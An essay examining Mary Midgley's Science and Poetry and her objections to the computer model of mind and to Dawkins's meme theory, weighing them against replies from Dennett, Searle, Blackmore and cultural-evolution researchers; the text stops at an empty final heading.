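# Mary Midgley's Science and Poetry (2001) on the mind as a computer

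## The book and the theories of mind it attacks

*Science and Poetry* (2001), by the British moral philosopher Mary Midgley (1919–2018), is about what goes wrong when people apply the methods of physics to subjects those methods do not suit, including the human mind and culture. Midgley studied at Oxford during the Second World War and taught philosophy at Newcastle University from 1965 to 1980. She did not publish *Beast and Man*, the first of her more than a dozen books, until 1978, according to Lesley Brown's obituary for Somerville College. The Irish Times' *Mary Midgley obituary* (2018) dates her public quarrel with the biologist Richard Dawkins to 1979, so she had been arguing about these matters for two decades when *Science and Poetry* came out.

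The book has twenty-one chapters in three parts. In the first part, Midgley discusses where scientific ideas of rationality came from. The last chapter of that part, "Memes and Other Unusual Life-Forms", is about Dawkins's theory of culture. The second part, "Mind and Body: The End of Apartheid" (chapters 7 to 14), is about consciousness, the self and fatalism, the belief that our thinking and choosing make no difference to what happens. The third part is about society and the environment. Her case about minds and memes is in chapters 6 to 14, and the general idea behind it is in chapter 1. The physicist Athene Donald, in *Science, Poetry and Gender* (2014), found the first part illuminating but the second "irrelevant and slightly dubious on the subject of consciousness".

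Much of this material probably began as separate essays. Kidd (2015), in *The Works of Mary Midgley*, lists five pieces from 1996 to 2000 whose titles are almost identical to chapter titles, and three of them belong to the part on mind: "One World – But a Big One", "Putting Ourselves Together Again" and "Being Scientific about Our Selves". Midgley also published a separate essay, "Why Memes?", in 2000. Durham University Library's *Mary and Geoff Midgley Papers* include a draft from December 1998, and she reused the essay for three chapters of *The Myths We Live By* (2003). This way of working may explain the looseness that reviewers noticed. Oberdiek (2003), in *Review of "Science and Poetry" by M. Midgley*, called the book sprawling and warned that it will annoy anyone who wants tight analytic arguments in a strict order, though he thought it hung together.

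### Visions before evidence

Midgley begins with an opponent. The chemist Peter Atkins had written in 1995 that poets and philosophers contribute little that is new to our understanding of the universe until scientists have made the discoveries. (She knew the essay at close quarters. Her own contribution to the same collection starts ten pages after the passage she quotes.)

Midgley answers by tracing the history of the atomic theory of matter, which reached Renaissance Europe mainly through *On the Nature of the Universe*, a poem by the Roman writer Lucretius. Greek philosophers had invented the theory, and Midgley grants that it would have reached later thinkers in some form without him, but she thinks the poem gave it force. Like the Greek philosopher Epicurus before him, Lucretius wanted to free people from a terror of the gods, not to solve a problem in physics. That terror drove them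 to useless and sometimes horrible precautions, including human sacrifice. Atomism suited his purpose because it explained natural events by the movements of matter alone. In the poem, atoms whirl through infinite space and occasionally combine, by pure chance, to form a world like ours. People could hope to learn how such a universe works, but there was no point in asking what it meant or whom it was punishing.

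The ancient atomists had almost no evidence for any of this. They held that each kind of atom has its own fixed and definite movements, but they could not describe any of these movements. Midgley compares their account to a sketch by the painter Turner, as opposed to an engineer's diagram, because they had an ideal of exactness but no exact theory. She does not fault them for this. The book's central claim is that detailed thought always depends on an "imaginative vision", her term for a general picture of the world that guides such thought before there is evidence for it. The atomists' picture gave people a reason to look for small moving parts and regular laws, and some reason to expect to find them.

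At the Renaissance a second picture joined the first. Europeans had by then built clocks and other complex machines, so they could imagine the world as a machine. Midgley says this image persuades because machines are by definition under human control, and people can understand them, in a sense completely, by taking them to pieces. If the world is a machine, people can take it apart too, and perhaps put it back together in a way that suits them better. The image attracts people partly for intellectual reasons and partly because it offers the prospect of control, though they may not notice the second reason. She thinks modern science came to seem feasible only once the two pictures had merged, and that nobody would have started work on it before then.

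Midgley uses determinism, the belief in a completely fixed physical order, as her example of a vision that people have mistaken for a finding. The belief goes beyond any possible evidence. Scientists adopted it because it seemed to guarantee that nature is regular everywhere, which made their enterprise look endlessly hopeful. By the twentieth century many of them treated it as an article of faith. Midgley says Einstein was talking metaphysics, not physics, when he objected to quantum mechanics by saying that God does not play dice.

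This history supports some versions of Midgley's claim better than others. Oberdiek reads her as holding that detailed thought depends on visions causally, morally, logically and epistemologically, and also for inspiration. The story of Lucretius is good evidence for the causal dependence and for the inspiration. It gives little support to the logical dependence, since a chemist today can accept atoms on the strength of experiments without sharing any of Lucretius's hopes, and the origin of a theory leaves open whether it is true. Midgley seems to accept this last point. Raymond Tallis, a professor of geriatric medicine, notes in his review *Life is too big for atomic minds* (Times Higher Education, 2001) that she regards particular scientific theories as open to test and does not conclude from their imaginative roots that scientists made them up.

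Midgley objects to a way of thinking that, in words Tallis quotes, extends the atomistic methods of physical science "into social and psychological inquiries where they work badly". Atomism here means explaining a thing by dividing it into its smallest separate units. It often goes with reductionism, the view that one basic kind of explanation can replace all the others. Midgley credits reductionism with connecting the physical sciences, and thinks this success is why people are tempted to apply it to everything else. For this reason Oberdiek rejects the charge that she is against science. She opposes scientism, the ambition to make science the only standard for what is reasonable.

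Midgley takes the unusual approach of criticizing theories of mind and culture through the pictures behind them. In *Mary Midgley*, a University of Oxford obituary, Sasha Lawson-Frost and Otto Räsänen observe that she did this throughout her career, and that she treated a position such as reductionism as part of a wider culture, while other philosophers would see it as a free-standing proposition to refute or amend. The risk is that a reader may never learn why intelligent people believed these theories. Their defenders had reasons, and did not think of themselves as in the grip of a picture.

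### Functionalism and the software comparison

Functionalism grew out of a difficulty about what mental states are. Descartes had taken the mind to be an immaterial soul, separate from the body, but by the middle of the twentieth century few philosophers of mind still believed him. The obvious replacement was to identify each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state, so that pain, for example, is a certain pattern of activity in certain nerve cells. But an octopus has a nervous system very unlike ours. In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that if pain is a pattern of activity in nerve circuits of the human sort, an octopus without such circuits cannot be in pain, however badly it is injured and however it behaves. It seems wrong to rule out pain in octopuses on those grounds alone.

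Functionalists instead define a mental state by its causes and effects. They say it can be made of any material that allows those causes and effects.

Suppose, for example, that an abacus user, a calculator and a person doing mental arithmetic each add 27 and 15. The abacus user adds seven and five on the units rod to get twelve, leaves two beads there and moves one extra bead on the tens rod, which then shows four. The calculator holds both numbers as patterns of high and low voltage, and its circuits add them column by column. The person doing mental arithmetic thinks "two, carry one". All three get 42. The carried one is a bead on the abacus, a voltage in the calculator and presumably some activity in the person's brain. These have almost nothing physically in common, but each is a carry because an overflow in one column causes it and it adds one to the next column.

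Functionalists propose that pains, beliefs and wishes, like the carry in addition, are defined by their causes and effects. Injury causes pain, and pain causes distress, a wish for it to stop and efforts to protect the injured part. On this view, anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether it is made of human nerve cells, octopus nerve cells or silicon. Because the effects of pain include other mental states, such as the wish for it to stop, a functionalist has to define a whole network of states together. A system needs the right internal states as well as the right output, since a card printed with "27 + 15 = 42" gives the right answer without carrying a one.

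On this view, a machine could have a mind if its inner states stood in the right relations to one another and to the world. An abacus does not have a mind merely because it can be used for sums, and a functionalist can hold that no existing computer has one.

People who compare the mind with software go further than functionalism, which is only the view that organisation is what counts. They add that the organisation is a program and that the brain is the hardware running it. The comparison is attractive partly because an engineer can describe a program in full without mentioning the machine, and the same program can run on machines built quite differently. Psychologists may therefore be able to describe thinking before neuroscientists finish describing the brain. The comparison also makes it somewhat less mysterious how a mind moves a body, since a program can control a printer without having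 a soul.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) gave this way of thinking one of its best-known forms. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) used the term "substrate neutrality" for the fact that a procedure gives the same result whatever material carries it out. Long division works as well in pencil as in ink, because the result depends on the logic of the steps. Dennett cared just as much that each step can be simple enough for something with no intelligence to perform. If so, a theorist can explain intelligence as the joint product of many unintelligent steps, without assuming a little thinker inside the head.

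In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett described the brain as hardware built differently from a desktop computer, with a great many processes going on at once. He described the conscious mind as a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as a program running on another computer. In his view, this virtual machine produces the familiar stream of one thought after another. He also compared our sense of our own minds to the icons on a screen, which let people use a computer without knowing what goes on inside it. Computer designers call this a user illusion, and the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2024) used the phrase in the title of her obituary of Dennett, *A very special user illusion*.

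### Memes

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) tried to explain how culture changes. He proposed that culture has its own units, called memes, which people copy from mind to mind much as living things copy genes from one generation to the next. His examples include tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of building arches. A scientist who hears a good idea passes it on to colleagues and students, and if the idea catches on, it spreads from brain to brain by imitation. Dawkins thought this possible because he took Darwin's theory to be about copying in general, with genes as only one case. Blackmore's *Gene and Meme*, which defends the idea, describes evolution as a procedure with three steps (variation, selection and heredity) that could run on chemistry, electronic circuitry or anything else. Some tunes and beliefs would then last simply because people readily copy them, whether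 or not they are true or benefit anyone.

Functionalism and meme theory are separate theories, although both rely on substrate neutrality and Dennett accepted both, even holding that memes largely make up the virtual machine in a human brain. Functionalism is a view about what makes something a belief or a pain, while meme theory is a view about why some beliefs spread and others die out. A person can hold either without the other. Putnam was defending functionalism in the 1960s, before Dawkins had coined the word "meme", and someone who rejects functionalism and thinks that beliefs just are structures in human brain tissue can still think that they spread by imitation and selection. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, in a comment that Dawkins quotes with approval, described a meme as a physical structure that exists millions of times over, once in each believer. Refuting meme theory would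 therefore not refute functionalism, so Midgley needs to argue separately that the software comparison keeps Descartes's division between mind and body and that thought does not come in units.

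## Is the mind a program running on the brain?

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote that life might conceivably evolve away from flesh and blood, in another ten billion years or so, and continue in an interstellar black cloud or a sentient computer. Midgley (2003), in *The Myths We Live By*, traces such hopes to two ideas: that software is the same whatever hardware it runs on, and that minds are only a kind of software. Much of her case against them is in chapters of that book which she reworked from essays published between 1997 and 2000, just before *Science and Poetry*. The argument she opposes runs as follows:

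1. An engineer can specify a program in full without mentioning any particular machine, and the program gives the same results on every machine that can run it.
2. A mind stands to its brain as a program stands to the machine running it.
3. So a psychologist can understand a mind without studying the body it belongs to, and an engineer could perhaps move it to another body or to a computer.

Midgley does not dispute premise 1, which is true of ordinary programs. The first half of the conclusion follows fairly directly from premise 2. The second half, that a mind could be moved to a computer, needs further argument, because an engineer moves a program by copying it and can leave the original running. Someone who accepts both premises can still say that the copy is a new person and that the original person has not moved.

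Some serious thinkers have concluded that if the mind is a program, it could outlive the body. Near the end of *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett says that if you are the program running on your brain's computer, you could in principle survive your body's death, as a program can survive the destruction of the machine it first ran on. Midgley also quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that the essence of our thinking will migrate to more capable and reliable machinery.

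The bluntest version of premise 2 that Midgley quotes comes from the cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) they call any living creature "fundamentally a type of computer" and a human being "a program designed to run on a particular hardware called a human body". They add that a living human being is a representation of a definite program. Midgley rightly calls this a strange jumble. A computer is a machine and a program is a set of instructions, so a human being cannot be both. The remark about representation is the easiest to defend, since a body organised in a certain way could represent a program, but in that case the human being is the organised body rather than a program running on it.

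### Clockwork, atoms, computers and genes

Midgley thinks people find premise 2 convincing largely because they live among computers. The picture of the world as a machine drew on the clockwork automata of the seventeenth century. Descartes, Newton and the mechanists who followed them supposed that the world's parts drove one another by direct contact. When physicists began to give up this picture at the end of the nineteenth century, the change deeply distressed the profession. Einstein and many others felt that rationality was under threat.

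After the Second World War, three more pictures arrived in quick succession. Atomic bombs and the promise of atomic power suggested that the world consists essentially of atoms. Computers suggested that everything is really information, and genetics suggested that living things are vehicles for their genes. These pictures call for different reductions, and Midgley says people have found it hard to relate them to one another. She also thinks that belief in each picture rises and falls with the success of its technology. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl greatly weakened belief in the atomic picture.

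If the Chernobyl accident could weaken people's belief in a picture of reality, they probably didn't hold that belief because of the evidence. But matter does consist of atoms, and the accident had no bearing on that. Rejecting a claim because of where people got it is the genetic fallacy. Physiologists describe the heart as a pump, and they are right, even though nobody could have thought of this before pumps existed.

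Midgley has a better argument, based on the track record of borrowed models. She writes that the seventeenth-century mechanists were wrong to suppose that the world was made of clockwork, and that a twentieth-century repetition of their overconfidence is unlikely to work out any better. She is discussing biotechnology, but the reasoning also applies to computers. This is a fair reason for caution about premise 2, but not a strong one, because there are only a few cases and some of the models were partly right.

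The modern idea of a computer also fits her history badly, because it was modelled on a person. In 1936, before there were electronic computers, the mathematician Alan Turing defined computation by analysing what a human clerk does with a pencil, paper and a list of rules. A clerk doing sums is a poor sample of human thought, but the comparison between that kind of thought and a program did not come from people being dazzled by a machine.

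Midgley grants that each new technology teaches us something, often something very important, and that we can rightly use it as a model as far as it is useful. She objects when one model drives out other ways of thinking, or when people forget that it is a model. Such people say that the brain is a computer made of meat in the same tone as they might say that penguins are birds. Dennett could answer that he has not forgotten anything. He means the comparison seriously and gives reasons for it, so a critic has to find something wrong with those reasons. If Midgley's account is right, the success of computers will make people more confident of premise 2 whether or not it is true. But machines that do more of what minds do are also some evidence for it.

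### Information as an abstraction

Midgley argues that information is an abstraction from mind and body, not a third kind of stuff added to Descartes's two or designed to replace them. People who say that everything is really information sometimes write as if it were an ingredient of the world alongside matter. Information is facts about the world, so anyone who says it causes things has to say where in the world the cause is. Otherwise, she thinks, it is as idle a notion as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. She makes this point against memes, but it applies to programs too.

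A railway timetable is an abstraction in this sense. It exists on paper, on screens and in the heads of railway staff, and it affects the trains only because drivers and signallers act on these copies.

Midgley sees a related mistake in treating one pattern of information as the complete explanation of an event. Someone could argue, she says, that the state of physics in Einstein's day left only one path open, so earlier physicists' work fully determined his next move. Explanations of this sort are often useful in hindsight, but this one picks out a single favoured pattern and neglects the rest of the world, including Einstein himself.

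The objection works well against Barrow and Tipler. An abstract program has no weight or age and cannot get ill, so a human being is not a program in that sense. The objection also works against any version of premise 2 on which the mind could leave one brain and travel to another.

This objection is much weaker against Dennett, who agrees that he is dealing in abstractions. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, he compares a self to an object's centre of gravity. A centre of gravity has no mass or colour, and its only physical property is its location in space and time. It is not a physical item, but the concept is respectable in Newtonian physics, and an engineer can use it to work out when a bus will tip over.

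A functionalist can also answer Midgley's question about where the causes are, because functional states always exist in some physical thing. On an abacus, the carried one is a bead, and the bead has the physical effects. Likewise, each person's belief is some condition of their brain, and that condition helps to move their arm. Functionalists say only that a different physical condition could have done the same job.

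However, the comparison with a centre of gravity gives little support to anyone's hope of leaving their body behind. Nobody can move a centre of gravity from one bus to another. A mechanic can only copy it, by loading the second bus so that its centre of gravity is in the corresponding place.

### Descartes's soul under another name

Midgley also charges the software comparison with residual dualism, because its supporters reject Descartes's soul but still treat mind and body as two separate things. This is her most serious objection to premise 2, and it depends on her view of where the words "mind" and "matter" come from. In *Souls, Minds, Bodies & Planets*, she calls them extreme abstractions, which Descartes and others deliberately designed to exclude each other. They wanted to keep the new science of physics apart from other forms of thought. When scientists took up consciousness again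 in the late twentieth century, they had only these old concepts, which were "devised to make it unspeakable" (Midgley 2016).

Midgley argues that theorists cannot escape from Descartes by removing the soul and keeping the rest of his account. Descartes could treat the body as a machine because he had a soul to account for the first-person point of view. She says that he designed the machine to fit the soul and that it cannot work on its own. She suspects that theorists who try to make it work end up bringing back something very like the soul.

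Dyson's sentient cloud illustrates Midgley's point. Its software, like a soul, has outlived the body and is supposed to be what always mattered about the person. Dyson acknowledged a debt to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who predicted in 1929 that our descendants would find it an advantage to contain no organic material at all. Bernal thought a civilised worker's limbs were parasites because they demand nine-tenths of the energy in the worker's food. Midgley sees in this a fear and hatred of the flesh, and an old habit of thinking of reason as male and of the body and its feelings as female. She jokes that Reason can finally divorce the unsatisfactory wife he has been complaining of since the eighteenth century and play computer games for ever with the boys.

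Midgley finds the same picture among enthusiasts for genetic engineering. The engineer who plans to redesign human bodies imagines himself outside them, living in his own only as a yachtsman might live in his boat. Even Descartes did not go so far, since he denied in the sixth of his *Meditations* that he was in his body merely as a sailor is in a ship. She also complains that more sober philosophers of mind rarely consider anything below the neck when they discuss the mind and the body.

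Still, software differs from Descartes's soul, which he thought could exist without a body. A program can do nothing without a machine, and everything the machine does has a physical cause. The American philosopher John Searle made the charge of dualism more precisely in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He granted that people who believe in thinking programs do not believe in two substances, but he called their view a residual form of dualism because it makes the mind independent of anything specific to brains.

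Searle also argued that running a program is not enough for having a mind. Suppose a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book, in English, for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to send back answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle's critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument succeeds.

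In *Science and Poetry*, Midgley relies on Searle for much of her answer to Dennett. One reviewer complained that her summary does not do justice to a complicated debate about language and the mind. This matters for premise 2 because Searle describes a case in which the program is present but understanding seems to be missing, which a history of technology cannot do. The same reviewer preferred Midgley's own argument, in the book's second part, that scientists who explain thought as purely mechanical are choosing and intending things while they do it. This is a good argument against anyone who denies that choices make a difference, but functionalists do not deny that, since they define a choice partly by its effects.

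Dennett could also protest that he had opposed the same idea as Midgley. In *Consciousness Explained* he attacked what he called the Cartesian theatre, a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner spectator to watch. He thought that many materialists had rejected the soul but still assumed there was such a place, which is very close to accusing them of residual dualism. He proposed instead the "multiple drafts" model, in which many processes in the brain interpret sensory input at the same time and keep revising the results. There is no final draft, and no single moment at which a result enters consciousness.

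Midgley praises this model as "a genuine attempt to depict the mind's own creative activity". But she objects to Dennett's remark that the self is a benign user illusion. She calls it a bit of residual dualism, because he assumes that by "self" people always mean a disembodied ghost. The word has many other uses, and a proof that there are no ghosts does not affect them.

Functionalists can also reply to the charge of dualism that their account need not be limited to the brain. Hunger has causes in the stomach and the blood, and it affects what people do with their hands. A full description of its role would include all of this, and could include a person's surroundings. Midgley gives a reason to include other people too. In *Science and Poetry* she points out that Descartes used a language, which people make together, to assert that individual minds are completely independent.

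Dennett moved closer to this view in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), where he wrote that nobody could tear him apart from his body and leave a clean edge, because his body contains as much of his values, talents and memories as his nervous system does. Midgley says almost the same thing when she writes that no line of perforations runs down the middle of a human being to show us where to tear.

Under this reply, the more of the body that functionalists include in the role of a mental state, the fewer things can fill that role, and interstellar clouds are among the first to be ruled out. An engineer who wanted to move a mind to a computer would have to supply something that performed the functions of the stomach, the blood and the hands. Functionalists can therefore answer the charge of dualism, but only with a version of the theory that makes the second half of the conclusion much harder to reach.

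### The universal acid

Dennett also took natural selection to be substrate-neutral, so he thought theorists could consider applying it to almost anything, including language, art, religion, ethics and science. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* he called it a universal acid that eats through nearly every traditional concept and leaves a changed view of the world behind. Midgley retorts that the acid seems selective, "trained to eat only other people's views".

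Midgley thinks Dennett is repeating an old mistake, that of applying one kind of explanation too widely. Physicists of Aristotle's school saw that purposes explain what people do, and used them to explain how stones behave too. Her closest parallel is the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". According to Spencer's law of evolution, matter passes from an "indefinite, incoherent homogeneity" to a "definite, coherent heterogeneity". He then found examples of this law everywhere, and a follower boasted that the theory covered the universe "from gas to genius".

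Spencer then concluded that society needed the utmost political freedom, and above all free trade. But nothing in the law favours free trade over, say, workers' freedom to control their working conditions. Midgley thinks Spencer got the conclusion from the economics of his day. The law was so abstract that he could read his own opinions into it and mistake them for science.

Darwin disliked this way of thinking. He wrote in his *Autobiography* that Spencer's deductive treatment of every subject was "wholly opposed to my frame of mind", and that Spencer's conclusions were more like definitions than laws of nature. Midgley also quotes the sixth edition of *The Origin of Species* (1872), in which Darwin protested that he had always called natural selection the main but not the only means by which species change.

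Darwin's protest in the *Origin* gives Midgley's argument little support. He meant that species also change in other ways, which leaves open whether selection works on things other than species. Midgley goes too far when she says that for Darwin natural selection was "strictly and solely" a biological idea. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he wrote that words struggle for existence within a language, and he called the survival of the favoured ones natural selection. In any case, Darwin could have been wrong about how widely his theory applied.

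Natural selection is also a more precise idea than Spencer's law, for which it is hard to imagine any test. Natural selection requires variation, heredity and selection, so a critic can check whether a proposed case has all three.

Midgley's objection is stronger against Dennett's use of substrate neutrality. Long division works in any medium, but this does not show that a particular page has any long division on it. Similarly, the fact that a procedure could run on any material is no evidence that it is running in a brain or a culture. Premise 1 therefore does not support premise 2, which needs its own evidence from psychology and neuroscience. Anyone who wants to explain culture by natural selection also has to find the things in it that people copy.

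## Can thought be divided into memes?

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins defined a meme as "a unit of cultural transmission, or a unit of imitation". He meant it to be a replicator, something that spreads by copying itself. A successful replicator lasts a long time and produces many accurate copies. Dawkins thought the number of copies mattered far more than how long any one of them lasted. The copy of "Auld Lang Syne" in his brain would die with him, but he expected other copies to be around for centuries.

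Dawkins asked how big a meme is, and whether a symphony is one meme or each movement, phrase or chord is one. Dennett answered that memes are "the smallest elements that replicate themselves with reliability and fecundity". By this rule, the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony are a meme, because they spread even among people who know nothing of Beethoven, but the notes D, F sharp and A are not, because three notes are too few to make a melody. Dennett compares these three notes to a codon, three DNA letters that appear throughout the genome but do too little by themselves to count as a gene. He sets no minimum length for either genes or memes.

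Midgley gives memes only nine pages in *Science and Poetry*. She makes her case more fully in "Why Memes?" and the chapters of *The Myths We Live By* that came from it.

### Currents and grains

In the 2003 book, Midgley argues that thought and culture cannot have units because they are patterns, like ocean currents. Sea water is a substance that a chemist can divide into molecules, but a current is a way the water moves within a wider system of movements. Scientists who want to know where sewage will go in the sea therefore start with the surrounding currents and seldom need a microscope. Midgley thinks customs and ideas are likewise ways people think, feel and act, so we understand them mainly by looking at what surrounds them.

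The biologist E. O. Wilson argued in *Consilience* (1998) that natural scientists had succeeded largely by reducing things to their elements, and that students of culture should look for its basic unit too. Midgley thinks this is the Aristotelians' mistake in reverse. They attributed purposes to stones, which have none, but "neither do cultures have particles", she says.

Midgley is right about Wilson's argument, but the comparison with currents proves less than she wants, because some patterns do have units. A gene is a pattern, an order of chemical letters in DNA, and a printed sentence is a pattern that people can copy exactly. Even with real currents, oceanographers make useful forecasts by dividing the sea into artificial boxes on a computer.

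Midgley also compares memes with phonemes, the units of sound that linguists proposed early in the twentieth century. Linguists could not agree on how to define them, and she concludes that speech is a continuum that people can divide in different ways for different purposes. But English speakers hear "bat" and "pat" as different words, even though a machine can produce a smooth series of sounds between them. Listeners sort a continuous range of sound into a few classes, so a language can have distinct units even though the sound is continuous.

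In *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013), the psychologist Liane Gabora argues that the representations in people's minds are neither discrete nor continuous. Each is spread over many neurons that respond to very small features, which is how one idea can call up another. If so, Midgley was right to doubt that thought is made of separate units, but the reason lies in how brains store ideas.

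Midgley's objection to Dennett's examples is stronger. His list of memes includes the *Odyssey*, wearing clothes and deconstructionism. The *Odyssey* contains stories that people remember and retell separately, such as those of the Cyclops and of Scylla and Charybdis, so it is not a smallest element, as Dennett's definition requires. "Wearing clothes" is a general term for a vast range of customs. Dawkins held that everyone who understands Darwinism has some essence of it in their head. Midgley answers that people who care about a doctrine constantly disagree about what is central to it (Marx said that he was not a Marxist), and that they take a moral stand when they do.

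Dawkins's test counts two beliefs as separate memes if some people hold the first without the second and others hold the second without the first. Many biologists of the late nineteenth century accepted that species share ancestors but doubted that natural selection was the main cause of change. Some creationists today accept that selection alters species a little but deny that species share ancestors. Darwinism is therefore at least two memes, whatever anyone thinks its true core is. However, the test works only if we can already tell when two people believe the same thing, and a creationist who "accepts selection" may mean much less by it than a biologist does.

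Meme theorists also reply that genes have no sharp boundaries. Dawkins had defined the gene as a "unit of convenience", a length of chromosome that cells copy accurately enough for selection to work on it. Gil-White, an anthropologist who warns against relying too heavily on the comparison with genes, quotes the philosopher David Hull's remark that only someone with an "incredibly simplistic notion of genes" would think memes look nothing like them. In *Do memes make sense?* (Free Inquiry, 2000), Blackmore says that a meme is whatever people imitate, so it can be a whole symphony if an orchestra copies all of it, or a few notes if someone picks up only those.

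Memes certainly exist under Blackmore's definition, since people obviously imitate one another. But a definition that requires only imitation cannot show that memes behave like genes. Geneticists can work with genes whose boundaries are unclear because cells copy the DNA sequence almost perfectly, wherever anyone draws the boundaries. Written texts and musical scores have similar sequences of letters and notes, but nobody has found an equivalent for customs or convictions.

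### Items of culture or hidden causes

Midgley points out that an atom of culture and a gene of culture would be very different. Atoms are what a thing is made of, while genes are hidden causes that biologists distinguish from the phenotype, the visible features they help to produce. But Dawkins's examples of memes are tunes, fashions and ways of making pots, which are visible features of culture. Midgley asks what memes could be if they are instead the hidden causes of these features. They do not seem to be physical objects or any familiar kind of thought, and she suspects they are occult entities like the animal spirits of old physiology.

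The early statements of the theory are muddled on this point, but Dawkins and Dennett tried to clear it up. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins said that a meme is information in a brain, and that tunes and fashions are its outward effects. Dennett also says that memes are information, but he thinks books and tools can carry it as well. He doubts that memes are a particular sort of brain structure, because the brain cells that stored the idea of bifocals in Benjamin Franklin's head are very unlikely to match those that store it in a child's head today, even though the idea means the same thing in both.

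Midgley objects that information is only an abstraction. She also argues that anyone who thinks of ideas as organisms that exist before they infest a mind must believe in mental things that exist independently of particular minds. This argument does not apply to Dennett, who holds that a meme needs a physical embodiment in some medium and goes extinct if every embodiment is destroyed.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber stated the worry about causes more carefully, in a passage that Dennett quotes. In his example, a host reads a copy of a recipe for Mornay sauce, forms an idea of what to do and follows it more or less well. The guest then gets indigestion from the sauce, not from the recipe. Dennett replies that scientists often predict things best by ignoring such details. For instance, they can predict that moths with camouflaged wings will have keen-sighted predators without tracing how each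 moth's genes built its wings.

Dennett admits that when theorists identify memes by their meaning, they can struggle to tell copying from independent invention. The more abstractly they describe a meme, the harder this becomes. *West Side Story* has the same plot as *Romeo and Juliet*, and we know its makers took the idea from Shakespeare because they said so. Otherwise, we might have thought they had invented the plot independently. Two distant peoples who both use boats may have invented them separately, but if both painted blue hexagons on the bows, one probably copied the other.

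Another difficulty with treating memes as the genes of culture is that culture has no fixed division between hidden causes and visible features. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he builds at work, because changes to his body do not rewrite his genes. But people sometimes copy the instructions and sometimes the product. A cook without a recipe can copy a soup by watching another cook make it, and will copy that cook's improvements and mistakes as well.

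### Copying that is not faithful

Dawkins admitted that he was on "shaky ground" about how accurately memes are copied. He had taken ideas from the biologist Robert Trivers and, by his own account, twisted them for his purposes and blended them with other people's. He suggested that memes might still be discrete, as genes are even when their effects seem to blend. Children's height, for example, looks like a blend of their parents' heights because many genes each make a small difference to it. But biologists had independent evidence for discrete genes, beginning with Mendel's experiments on peas, and Dawkins had none for discrete memes.

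In a passage that Midgley quotes with some relish, Dennett goes further and says that brains are not much like photocopiers, because they seem designed to "transform, invent, interpolate, censor" whatever comes in. For example, his three-year-old grandson, who loved construction machinery, once came out with "Pop! goes the diesel". Dennett also cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's point that each thinker who worked on the theory of relativity improved it on purpose, and that it did not arise from millions of random errors in copying some earlier idea.

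Midgley asks what is left of the parallel with genes after this. Dennett answers that memes' lines of descent may be too muddled for anyone to trace, but that this limits only what we can find out, and natural selection could still be at work. His answer does not fit well with his own account of evolution, in which selection stops working if the mutation rate rises a little too high. Inaccurate copying could therefore stop selection as well as make descent hard to trace.

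Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who build mathematical models of cultural change, gave a better answer in *Five Misunderstandings about Cultural Evolution* (2008). They argued that culture can evolve without discrete units or accurate copying. Suppose that arrows 75 centimetres long fly best and that the arrows in a village average 65. Novices copy the best hunters, whose arrows average 70, but each copy comes out up to five centimetres too long or too short. If errors in both directions are equally common, they cancel out, and the new arrows also average about 70. The next generation again copies its best hunters and gets closer to 75, even though the copying is inaccurate and length does not come in discrete units.

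Midgley's point about units holds in this model, but it doesn't justify rejecting evolutionary explanations, because the arrows still improve by variation, inheritance and selection. She could still say that the model assumes what most needs explaining in human affairs. The novices want to hunt well and have some idea of who is good at it, but in religion or politics people disagree about both what to want and whom to admire.

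### Is belief in memes an infection?

Meme theorists often illustrate the theory with beliefs they dislike. Dennett's examples include a "meme for faith", which he says discourages the kind of criticism that might get rid of it. Midgley replies that if the theory is universal, it must cover all thought, including the thinking that led Dennett to believe in memes. She calls it a deplorable habit to explain away opponents' views as symptoms of folly. In her view, a universal theory of memes would make this the only way to explain any belief, so nobody could claim to hold the theory for good reasons.

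The conclusion does not follow, since a belief can spread because people test it and it passes. Blackmore says that science is also a group of memes, but that scientists, unlike religious believers, have a method for questioning their own claims and rejecting false ones. Belief in memes could in principle spread this way.

But this defence makes the theory less interesting. If people accept an idea because of the evidence, the evidence explains why it spread, and calling the idea a good replicator adds nothing. Dennett sees this, and says meme theory deserves acceptance only if it helps us understand the exceptions, where bad ideas spread or good ones fail. Boudry and Hofhuis (2016), in *Attack of the Memes!*, narrow the theory further. They reject "panmemetics", the view that all culture consists of swarms of selfish agents, and compare only certain systems of false belief to parasites.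 Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, they accept that talk of memes is "vacuous or superfluous" unless its defenders can explain how an idea could come to have purposes of its own.

Midgley also thinks meme theory leads to fatalism. Oberdiek notes that she regards fatalism, not determinism, as the real threat to freedom. Blackmore calls people "meme machines", and Midgley takes this to mean that alien viruses built us for their own ends and that we can have no purposes of our own. She doubts anyone could live by such a doctrine. In Free Inquiry, Blackmore replies to such critics that she will not reject a theory because its consequences are unwelcome, and that she sees no reason to expect people to behave much worse if they stopped believing in an inner self.

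Blackmore is right that unwelcome consequences do not make a theory false, but fatalism is not a consequence of this theory. Dennett gives the example of a priest who has taken in the idea of celibacy, perhaps as a small child. Although the idea came from other people, it is now part of who he is, and his decision to live by it makes a great difference to his life. Dennett says that the independent mind defending itself against foreign memes is a myth. Fatalism seems to follow only if memes are separate from the person, as in Humphrey's comparison of a meme to a virus that parasitises the brain. Midgley is right to object to that picture, and Dennett, who also writes of memes invading and infesting brains, did much to spread it.

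### The witch-hunts

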